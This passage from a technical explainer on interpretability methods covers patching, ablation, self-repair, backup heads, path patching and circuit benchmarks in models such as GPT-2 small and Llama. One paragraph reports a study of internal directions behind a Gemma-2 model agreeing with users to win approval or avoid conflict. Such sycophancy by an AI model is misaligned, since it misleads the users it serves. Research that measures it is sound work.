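An unrelated control task tests whether an early peak only reflects the model taking in the changed word. The control should change a word at the same position, but the model should need that word for a different purpose. For the persona study, the control could mention a student with a red or a blue pencil and ask for the pencil's colour. Suppose the first MLP block recovers 0.5 in both tasks, while the middle attention layers recover 0.4 in the persona task and 0.1 in the control. The early peak would then be what we should expect for any changed word, and the search for a persona mechanism should begin in the middle layers.

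A single control task can't separate intake from computation whose result both tasks use. It helps to compare tasks that require different amounts of knowledge about the same word. Repeating a landmark's name only requires recognising its tokens, while naming its city also requires looking up a fact. If an early MLP block matters much more for naming the city than for repeating the name, it is probably doing more than intake.

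The other control tests when later layers start depending on the early signal and when they stop. Csordás and colleagues find the stopping point with a method they call residual erasure. After a chosen layer, they replace the state at one token with an average state that carries no specific information, leave the other tokens alone, and measure how much the answer changes. Once erasing the token no longer affects the answer, the remaining layers no longer depend on its state. In Llama 3.1 8B, every token of a simple arithmetic question mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and erasing any of them after that had little effect.

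To find the beginning, a researcher could block later tokens from attending to the signal's position up to a chosen layer and allow it afterward. In the imaginary 12-layer landmark model, where an MLP block in layer 3 looks up the city and a head in layer 8 moves it, the results would be as follows.

| Intervention at the landmark's position | Up to layer 7 | Up to layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the state after the layer | Answer lost | Answer kept |
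| Block attention from later tokens through the layer | Answer kept | Answer lost |

Both tests identify layer 8 as the only one that reads the landmark's position.

The timing alone doesn't show whether the model had already found the city when the information moved. To check, the researcher could copy the layer 8 head's output from a prompt about the Colosseum into a question about who designed the Eiffel Tower. If the head carries only a city, the patch shouldn't make the model name the Colosseum's designer. If it carries the landmark's identity, the patch might, and the city lookup would have to come after layer 8. An early peak at the landmark's name would then reflect the model processing the name rather than looking up the city.

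## Removing layers and components: necessity and backup

A successful patch shows that a component's activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour while the rest of the model processes the corrupted prompt. It doesn't show that the component is necessary for the behaviour on the clean prompt. To test necessity, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and ablate (remove) the component by replacing its output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over many texts (mean ablation), or its output on a different text (resample ablation).

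### Two layers, two tests

Suppose a behaviour depends on only two layers, A and B. We restore a layer by copying its clean output into the corrupted run, and remove it by copying its corrupted output into the clean run. The results depend on how the two layers combine.

| How the layers combine | Recovery from restoring A alone | Share lost by removing A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either layer is enough | 1 | 0 |
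| The model needs both | 0 | 1 |
| B works on A's output | 1 | 1 |
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If either layer A or layer B is enough to produce the behaviour, restoring A brings it back in full, but removing only A changes nothing because B is still there. A researcher who used only patching would conclude that the behaviour is in A, and might try to switch it off by damaging A, which would fail. If they instead used only ablation, testing A and then B, they would conclude that neither matters.

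If the model needs both layers, the errors are reversed. With patching alone, neither layer appears to be involved, while with ablation alone, each appears responsible for the whole behaviour.

Restoring or removing both layers together gives a result of 1 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish the four cases. Restoring A alone doesn't separate the first row from the third, and removing A alone doesn't separate the second from the third, but the two tests together identify the row. In a real model, though, nobody knows in advance which component is B, and a removal can also look harmless for reasons unrelated to a second route.

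### Self-repair

The first examples came from the indirect-object task. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, other heads took over copying the right name. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers while a model completed factual statements, found that later layers compensated, and named this the Hydra effect. The same year, McDougall and colleagues explained part of the indirect-object case. They found that some heads lower the score of a word the model is already about to repeat, and do so less when an ablation has weakened that prediction.

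These studies used narrow sets of prompts or removed large parts of the model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text. For each head, they first calculated the direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the correct next token without passing through any later component. They then replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how far the logit really moved:

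$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and researchers replace the head's output so that this effect falls to about zero. If the logit drops by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. Researchers relying on this ablation alone would estimate the head's contribution at 0.2, less than half its direct effect.

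Many heads in Pythia-1B showed this pattern over a million tokens, as did many later-layer heads in six other models, the largest being Llama-7B. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules, such as the idea that models repair 70% of the loss in late layers.

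Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that pointed in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. For a head that affects only the final stream, with $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after removal,

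$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If the correct token's logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the divisor ratio is 1.02, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat the figure as rough. Rescaling should matter less in studies that use logit difference, because it raises the wrong answer's logit too. With the same divisor ratio, a logit difference of 3 would grow by only 0.06.

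Removing a component can also have a smaller effect when a later component was cancelling part of its output. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit drops by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often accounted for much of it, though the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

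In early layers, removing a head could instead make later components perform worse, so the logit fell by more than the head's direct effect. A depth profile from single ablations may therefore exaggerate the importance of early layers relative to late ones. Some of the extra damage reflects real importance, because later components use what early layers write. But some may arise because the ablation gives those components inputs they never receive in normal use.

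Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out after partial repair. This argument fails when repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers.

### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reran the name-mover experiment on GPT-2 small. The model gave the correct name a logit 2.57 higher than the other name. Removing the three main name movers reduced this margin by only 0.28, while the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

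An ordinary ablation can miss a backup because the backup may do nothing until the main component has gone. Conditional co-ablation therefore tests each head twice:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
2. Remove one candidate head, $u$, and record the logits, $z_u$.
3. Put the candidate back, remove the known main heads, $M$, and record $z_M$.
4. Remove the main heads and the candidate together, and record $z_{M,u}$.
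5. Calculate how much the candidate's effect has grown:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(z_M - z_{M,u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts and positions. The experimenter repeats steps 2 and 4 for every candidate and ranks the heads by growth.

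In the two-layer example, suppose A is the known main component. Removing A raises B's effect from 0 to 1 if either layer alone is enough, lowers it from 1 to 0 if the model needs both, and leaves it unchanged if each supplies half. The method also removes all three main heads at once, so it can find a backup that becomes active only when all of them are missing.

Gong and colleagues ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small this way. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads that were at similar depths and did similar damage. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

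The method still ranks some heads that aren't backups above some that are. Its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, was 0.557, where 1 is perfect. The test also favors the method, because researchers first identified these backups by how their outputs changed when the main heads were missing, and the method uses a similar comparison.

A freezing experiment gives evidence that doesn't depend on those earlier labels. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the eight highest-ranked candidates at their normal outputs, which stopped them from compensating. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the eight documented backups were frozen and 0.27 when eight random heads were. The selected heads therefore compensate for some of the loss. But the model still preferred the right name by about 1.4 logits, more than half the original margin,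 while the frozen heads still made their normal contributions.

Other tests gave less clear results. Gong and colleagues say that removing their selected heads closely reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups, but the two margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. Across twelve other test cases, growth agreed only weakly with a separate measure of repair (average rank correlation 0.123). The method also needs a set of main heads to start from, so it can extend a known circuit but not find one from scratch.

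### Neighbouring layers that counteract each other

Removing a layer can also have a small effect because the next layer would have deleted part of its output anyway. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Over about 100,000 tokens, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so they partly opposed each other. If layers only built on one another, these vectors should be unrelated or point in similar directions. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

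The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, but not in GPT-2 or Phi. Where it appeared, it was mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. It was absent early in OLMo 7B's training and visible by about a fifth of the way through, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of one layer's output and found that the next layer adjusted its correction to match, which rules out a coincidence of directions.

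Suppose two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of −0.2, so the second layer cancels 20% of what the first one wrote. If an experimenter removes the first layer and the cancelling part of the second layer's output disappears too, the net loss is only 80% of the first layer's contribution. Patching has the same problem because the next layer can also cancel part of a restored output, so both tests measure the effect that remains after the next layer has responded.

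This correction is separate from the backup heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, since GPT-2 doesn't show the correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers produce several candidate features and that the next layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, some of the features researchers find right after an important early layer may be gone one layer later.

### Several routes to one fact

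The most direct evidence for distributed computation comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers must process a name before a model can recall a fact about it. In their example, the prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and the answer is "German". The corrupted prompt replaces her name with Bill Gates's, so its answer is "English".

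They first found where processing of the name could stop. To test a layer, they copied the state at the name's tokens after that layer into the same tokens at every later layer, so the later layers could read the state but not change it. The end point was the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German".

They then looked for layers that the name could skip. Suppose the end point is layer 9. To test a jump to layer 4, they put Merkel's initial embedding directly into layer 4 and gave the skipped layers the activations for Gates. They counted the jump as valid if the model still answered "German". At each step, they chose the longest valid jump, then searched again from the layer where it landed. In their example, the name could jump to layer 4 but not layer 5, and then from layer 4 to layer 8.

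Each successful path therefore shows both that its layers are sufficient for the answer and that the skipped layers are unnecessary, because they received information about the wrong person.

To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues removed the limit set by the end point, which allowed longer jumps into deeper layers. For each model, they ran both searches on 2,000 factual prompts that the model answered correctly.

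| Result | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average end of the main path, counting from layer 0 | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average steps in the main path, including the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average end of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
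| Average steps in the alternative path, including the embedding | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The main paths are less scattered than the paper's title suggests. Two-thirds of LLaMA's main paths skip no layers. On average, LLaMA's main paths skip 0.7 layers and end at layer 4.61, so the name passes through almost 90% of the layers up to that point, compared with about 78% in Qwen. Measuring layer use at the name's tokens would show strong concentration in the early layers of both models, even though several of those layers take part.

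The paths don't establish Hochman and colleagues' conclusion that the models store each fact across several layers. As the researchers acknowledge, an essential layer may store none of the fact and only prepare the name for a lookup or convert the result into a form that later layers can use.

The state at the end of the path was often not enough. When all the later layers received that state but all the earlier ones had Gates's activations, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, later tokens evidently needed information from the name at layers before the end of the path. About 15% of all paths needed to pass correct information to later tokens as early as layer 0, which is hard to explain if the model sends only finished facts. The model may pass on the person's identity and retrieve some of the fact elsewhere.

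The alternative paths are better evidence of redundancy because they show that a model can often recall a fact when most of its usual early processing of the name is missing. In about a third of the prompts, the start of the main path also worked with the end of an alternative one, so the models had more than two usable combinations. But an alternative counted as different even if it shared some layers with the main path, so the share of facts with two fully separate paths could be lower than 80%.

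Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether models ever use these deeper paths in ordinary processing. The paths' locations also depended partly on the test. When the skipped layers received an earlier state of the right name instead of activations for Gates, the paths' average end in LLaMA moved from layer 13.93 to 17.73, though the number of steps hardly changed. The search was not exhaustive and could have missed other paths. It also restricted processing only at the name's tokens. Every layer could still run at the other tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about how widely the model distributes the rest of the processing.

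### Recovery without necessity in Pythia-1B

*In-Context Fixation* appears to show a small set of components that is sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's main task, Pythia-1B was given eight examples all labeled "cat", then a description of a dog. It gave "dog" an average probability of 0.048, compared with 0.443 when the examples had balanced labels. Copying the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from the balanced run raised the probability to 0.431. The reported recovery was 98.4%, with a 95% interval of 84 to 112%.

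These layers were unusually effective. *In-Context Fixation* tested all 560 sets of three layers, and only one set did better. The average set recovered 18%. The best single head recovered 16.7%, the best two 39.1%, and the best four 87.6%. Those four heads are in layers 7, 8 and 10, which don't exactly match the chosen layers. The effect was less concentrated in Llama-3.2-1B, where the best three layers recovered only 41.9%.

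In the removal experiment, by contrast, setting heads to zero left the probability of "dog" near zero, so the model seemed to stay fixated on "cat". *In-Context Fixation* concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary, and suggests that other pathways compensate when they are missing.

The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. It removed the heads that a different method, direct logit attribution, had identified. That method's top two heads were in layers 10 and 11, and only one of them belongs to the group of four. The paper therefore doesn't clearly show what happens when the group that recovered 87.6% is removed.

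Removing the heads also made the model worse at the balanced version of the task. If the model had become less able to answer "dog" in general, the probability of "dog" would have stayed low even if the fixation had disappeared. A better test would also measure the probability of "cat" and of unrelated words.

Whether the patch tests sufficiency or necessity also depends on which behaviour we mean. The patch copies activations from a run without fixation into a run with it, and shows that the copied outputs are sufficient to restore the sensible answer. For fixation, the same patch is a removal test, because it overwrites the outputs that the all-cat examples produced. Fixation then almost disappears, which suggests that it depends on those outputs. Zeroing a head, by contrast, removes the evidence for "cat" without supplying any for "dog".

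One could test whether the four heads are sufficient for fixation by copying their outputs from the all-cat run into the balanced run and checking whether the model starts to answer "cat". Replacing the same heads' outputs in the all-cat run with average outputs would show whether the heads are necessary for this error.

### Damage that is hard to locate

Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles*, damaged a model and tried to infer the damage from its mistakes. They used LLaVA-Vicuna 1.6 13B, which takes both images and text and has 40 language layers. In each of 4,840 configurations, they added random noise to some or all of the weights in one layer, then asked the model to name 175 pictures.

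A separate neural network learned to predict the damage from the model's responses. Its inputs included the rates of different errors, such as substituting related words or inventing words, and other features of the responses. It predicted the proportion of damaged weights moderately well ($R^2$ = 0.57) and the strength of the noise less well ($R^2$ = 0.32). It identified the exact layer only 14.8% of the time, though this was above the 2.5% expected by chance.

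The prediction was still within five layers of the right one 77.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% by chance. The exact layer was also impossible to identify in about 9% of the configurations, because no weights were damaged and the model was unchanged.

Yang and colleagues then applied the predicted damage to a fresh copy of the model, which closely reproduced the original errors in 81.4% of cases. In a second set of runs, the rate was 79.9%. It fell to 62.8% when they chose the layer at random but kept the predicted amount of damage, and to 42.4% when they kept the predicted layer but used an average amount of damage. The amount of damage mattered more than its location, but choosing the layer at random still lowered the rate by 17 percentage points.

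They interpret this as evidence that many layers are functionally redundant, but damaging two layers can cause similar errors even if the layers do different jobs. For example, damaging a layer that recognises an object and damaging one that retrieves its name could both produce the wrong word, even though neither layer could replace the other.

Layers 0 to 2 were the easiest to identify, with an average accuracy of 36.1%, compared with 12.3% for layers 3 to 35. This fits the finding that deleting the first layer does unusual damage. It also suggests that a stable early peak may be easier to find than a stable peak in the middle of the network, even if early and middle layers both do specific work. The experiment covered only one model and one task. Because it damaged whole layers, it can't show whether the heads within a layer are interchangeable.

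### What high recovery with low necessity means

When a patch restores a behaviour but removing the same component hardly affects it, we can reject the claim that the component is the model's only route to the behaviour, but we can't conclude that processing is diffuse. The result could be the same whether the model has a main circuit with one backup or twenty layers that could each produce the behaviour. In a late layer, rescaling or the loss of a cancelling component could also hide much of the damage, even without a second route.

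Removing components cumulatively helps to separate these possibilities. If the model has one main route and one backup, the behaviour should survive the loss of either but fail when both are removed. If many layers each contribute a little, the behaviour should weaken gradually as more are removed. The experimenter should also remove random sets of components of the same size and depth as a control, because any model will fail if enough of it is missing.

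The evidence from GPT-2 small is closer to the first pattern. The three main name movers and eight documented backups make up less than 8% of its heads, and removing them together does far more damage than expected from their separate effects. The factual-recall results are more mixed, because the usual path is concentrated in early layers, but deeper layers can often take over and several combinations work.

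A small circuit with backups could still be reusable if the same main heads and the same backups were used across prompts, though its description would have to include both. If different components took over on each prompt, a stable peak layer would identify only the route the model normally uses. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to remove the main components and identify the replacements separately for each prompt.

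## Finding the circuit behind an important layer

Each layer of GPT-2 small contains 12 attention heads and an MLP block. To claim a circuit, a researcher who knows that a layer matters still has to find out which of these 13 components are responsible for the behaviour, what inputs they use and where their outputs go. The researcher also has to test whether those components account for the behaviour when the rest of the model can't contribute. Activation patching can narrow a layer down to single heads, but it lets a head's altered output reach everything downstream. To trace a connection between two components, the researcher has to change only what one receives from the other.

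### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this purpose, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a general formalism for claims about localisation. To test whether head A affects the output through a later head B, the experimenter runs the model four times:

1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run a prompt that lacks the relevant information and store A's output. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues used the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.
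3. Run the original prompt with A's output from step 2. Hold every other head at its output from step 1, let the MLP blocks respond, and record the input that reaches B.
4. Run the original prompt again, giving B the recorded input and letting everything after B respond normally.

If the logit difference drops, B was using information from A. Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks routes from A to B through a third head. The path can still pass through MLP blocks, which a single arrow in a diagram doesn't show. To measure A's direct effect on the output, the experimenter treats the logits as B and stops after step 3.

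In the imaginary landmark model, activation patching identified layers 3 and 8 but not the connection between them. With path patching, we could give the layer 8 head the Colosseum version of layer 3's output and leave its other outgoing paths unchanged. The answer would change from "Paris" to "Rome". Changing all the other paths instead would have no effect on the answer.

As *The Same But Different* (2024) points out, path patching only identifies important heads. Finding out what they do takes further experiments.

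### A circuit from the first layer to the last

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output of GPT-2 small and found that only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on it. Replacing the outputs of the name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero), sharply lowered the logit difference. Replacing the outputs of the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, raised it.

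Wang and colleagues then found that the name movers gave an average of 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object's name. To test for copying, they took the residual stream at a name and calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name. For every name mover, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

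Path patching then identified four earlier heads, in layers 7 and 8, that influence where the name movers attend. Tracing further back from these heads gave the circuit below, shown for the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Heads | Position where they act | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
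| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | Signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | Second "John" | Signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final word | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final word | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | Final word | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | Final word | Copy "Mary" if the main name movers are missing |

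The circuit extends from a duplicate-token head in the first layer to a negative name mover in the last. A researcher who measured only direct effects on the output would place the behaviour in layers 9 to 11, while one who examined only the second "John" would place it earlier. Because a circuit can span many layers, a broad layer profile is not evidence against one.

The diagram also leaves out computation that the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads and left the MLP blocks running. The model still did well when they removed any single MLP block other than the first layer's, but it could not do the task when they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer. The circuit of 26 heads therefore describes how attention solves the task with help from the MLP blocks.

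### Induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated text, and they can't work within a single layer because they read the output of a head in an earlier one. Suppose "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" comes up again. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head has written at "Potter" that the word before it was "Harry". In the later layer, an induction head at the new "Harry" uses that information to attend to "Potter" and raise its score as the next word. Patching might give a tall peak at either layer, but half of the mechanism would be in the other.

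In the indirect-object circuit, the induction heads at the second "John" attend to "went", which they would normally predict as the next word. Here, later heads instead use their output to detect that "John" is repeated and to locate its first mention. Knowing what a head does in one setting therefore isn't enough to determine what it contributes in another.

### Scoring every edge

Path patching is slow because it tests one connection, or one group of connections, at a time. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, with more than 11,000 possible connections between them. Edge attribution patching, the fast approximation that Li, Sen and colleagues used for their entropy figures, estimates the effects of all these connections from a few runs.

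It relies on the residual stream being a sum. If the output of component $u$ changes, the input to every later component $v$ changes by the same vector, before any normalisation or response from components in between. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left(z_u^{\text{corrupted}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\right) \cdot \nabla_{x_v} m$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$, $x_v$ is the input to $v$, and $m$ is the logit difference. The procedure is as follows:

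1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Calculate the gradient of the clean run's logit difference at every component's input, using one backward pass.
3. Calculate the score for each pair of components and average it over prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the largest scores, usually ignoring their signs.
5. Give all the other edges their corrupted values and check whether the behaviour survives.

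If the output of $u$ changes by (−0.5, −1) and the gradient at $v$ is (2, 0.5), the score is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.5. The estimate assumes that the logit difference changes linearly, so it can be poor for large changes. It also treats each edge separately, so it can miss edges that compensate for each other when one is corrupted. The check in step 5 is therefore essential.

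### Testing a proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for evaluating a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the full model, complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant components.

A faithful circuit can still omit components or include unnecessary ones. In the earlier case, either layer A or layer B is enough for a behaviour, so a circuit containing only A is faithful but incomplete. Removing A from both the circuit and the full model reveals the omission, because the circuit then fails while the model still works using B. A circuit containing A, B and an idle component C is complete but not minimal. Removing one component at a time wouldn't distinguish C from A and B, since removing any one of them has no effect. To test whether a given component matters, the experimenter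 has to remove other components first and then check whether removing that component changes the behaviour.

The indirect-object circuit did much better on these criteria than a simpler faithful circuit, but failed the most demanding tests. The result also depends on how the experimenter removes everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues replaced each outside head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. These averages preserved information about grammar, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between the names more than how it predicts that a name should come next.

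Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits. It covers indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For a circuit $C$ in a full network $N$, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is again the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. This is the recovery formula with the full network in place of the clean run and the empty circuit in place of the corrupted one.

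The benchmark tests each method on circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots f against size. The area under the curve is the circuit performance ratio (higher is better). The area between the curve and f = 1 is the circuit-model distance (0 is best). A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might reach f = 1.2, which would improve its performance ratio but worsen its distance, because the full model uses those heads.

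These are some of the distances:

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution to nodes | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Attribution to edges | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Attribution to edges, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Node circuits perform poorly partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges. Including a whole layer would be even coarser.

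A method can have a distance near zero without having found a tiny circuit, because the area is calculated over the proportion of edges, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only 1% of that range. Random edges score 0.75, the same score f would produce if it stayed at 0 until half the edges were included, then rose in a straight line to 1. For a claim about a compact circuit, the value of f at that circuit's size is more informative than the area.

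Even exact patching of single edges can be misleading. It gave the best distance for GPT-2 small on indirect objects (0.02), but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where attribution with integrated gradients reached 0.03. In a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, exact patching ranked the true edges worse than chance. They suggest that it did poorly because it used fewer examples and tested edges one at a time, while the benchmark ablates many together.

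### Several computations in one layer

Two behaviours that depend on the same layer may use different heads, neurons or directions within it. A second part of *MIB* shows that even a single vector can carry more than one piece of information. To answer a multiple-choice question, a model might first work out the position of the right option and then retrieve its letter. Mueller and colleagues copied states between questions with different letters and answer positions, so that transferring the position should lead to a different answer from transferring the letter. In Gemma-2 2B, copying the full residual stream vector gave the answer expected from transferring the position in at most 69% of cases at any layer. Copying only a set of directions trained to carry the position raised this to 96%. The full vector also carried the letter, which interfered with the test.

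The number of directions a layer uses can vary greatly with depth. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model whose MLP units are easier to interpret than usual. Some are intersection units, each of which combines two detectors and responds only when both find their features. Removing any one of these units barely affected the model's loss, but removing all of them raised it by 0.65.

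Many units might be copies of one another, or each computation might be spread over units that all contribute something different. Oskin tested which explanation was right by removing the intersection units' combined output in one layer, then adding back only the part that lay along a few directions. The number of directions needed would be small if the units were copies and large if the computation was spread out.

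| | Layer 0 | Layers 9–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions needed | 4, restoring 95% of the effect | About 256 |
| Units per operation | About 180 near-copies | 15 to 40 that combine |
| Correlation of the best single unit with the operation | Above 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.7 |

The residual stream in this model has 768 dimensions, so the late layers needed about a third of them. Loss on text reflects everything the units do there, including work for many unrelated behaviours, so two behaviours that both peaked at layer 10 could depend on quite different directions. At layer 0, they would probably share the same few directions, but most other text would use those directions too. The results come from one type of unit in one training run of an unusual model, so the figures may not apply to ordinary transformers.

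Activation size was a poor guide to importance. In every layer, one direction accounted for 74 to 90% of the variance in the intersection units' output, but restoring that direction alone at layer 10 recovered only 3.7% of the loss. This is a reason to be cautious about neuron rankings based on activation differences, such as those by Herring and colleagues.

A compact representation doesn't imply a compact circuit either. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted a Gemma-2 model to agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Across 948 situations, they compared the model's internal states with those under a neutral prompt and extracted eight main directions of difference for each motive. Adding these directions to neutral runs recovered 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing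 them from runs prompted with the same motive had an effect of less than 7%.

The two percentages use different scales, so the small effect of removal may not be evidence of the redundancy that Jain and colleagues infer from it. They measured recovery as a share of the change that the motive caused, and removal as a share of the damage from zeroing the layer. Since the motives changed the model's states only slightly, removing a motive completely might do far less damage than zeroing the layer. The experiment also removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could read the prompt again.

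The eight directions summarise the heads' combined output without identifying the heads. According to one of the paper's main findings, the three motives largely share the same heads and only warmth uses specialised ones, although the abstract describes "distinct attention circuitry". The important layer also depended on the measurement. Among the six layers tested, the motives were easiest to tell apart at layer 18, but removing their directions had the largest effect at layer 22 for warmth and layer 26 for conflict avoidance.

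### More than one set of heads

Li and Subramani found that two methods can identify different sets of components in transformers, even at the level of heads and MLP blocks. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested whether two sets with almost no components in common could have similar causal effects in Mamba-2. Mamba-2 carries a compressed state from token to token instead of attending to earlier tokens as a transformer does. Each head has a gate that controls how strongly a token updates that state.

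Jiang and Zhang looked for heads that handle boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line. One method selected heads whose gates responded specifically to the start of a text, and the other selected those with the highest activations. In the 2.7B model, each set contained 254 heads, with 13 in common. The table compares the increase in loss from removing each set with the increase from removing random sets of the same size. A negative value means that removing the random sets increased the loss more.

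| Model and tokens scored | Start-specific set | High-activation set | Start-specific, without shared heads | High-activation, without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, new lines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, new lines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

The shared heads can't explain everything, because in every row at least one set still matters without them. But both sets still matter without them only in the last row. At the start of a text in the 2.7B model, the high-activation set's effect came mostly from the 13 shared heads, and removing its other 241 heads did no more damage than removing random ones. The two sets have few heads in common, but they overlap more among the heads that produce their effects.

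Similar damage also doesn't show that the model has two alternative circuits, because both sets could be necessary parts of the same circuit. Showing that the sets are alternatives would require testing whether each is sufficient without the other.

Jiang and Zhang report that the failure doesn't appear in four Pythia transformers. They suspect that Mamba-2 is vulnerable because each gate serves a whole group of channels. Their proposed check is still useful for transformers. It involves selecting a second set of heads by a different method, then removing the heads that appear in only one of the two sets.

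### Where the responsible weights are

Since activation patching also picks out components that only relay information, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, asked instead which weights account for the difference between a base model and an instruction-tuned version of it. They gave both models the same prompt and proceeded as follows:

1. Find a direction in a middle or late layer that represents the instruction, by comparing the tuned model's states with and without it.
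2. Measure how closely each model's state aligns with that direction, and take the difference between the two models as the gap to close.
3. Copy the weights of one head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model.
4. Measure the share of the gap that this closes.

One task was to answer in English using only capital letters. In Llama-3.2-3B, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in the early layers. Removing a few of the middle heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons help form the instruction signal and the middle heads gather and route it.

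Tracing backward from the heads supports this connection. For the capital-letter task, the neurons that appeared to supply the 20 top-ranked heads overlapped by an average of 51% with those found by weight patching. Across six tasks, the average was 35%.

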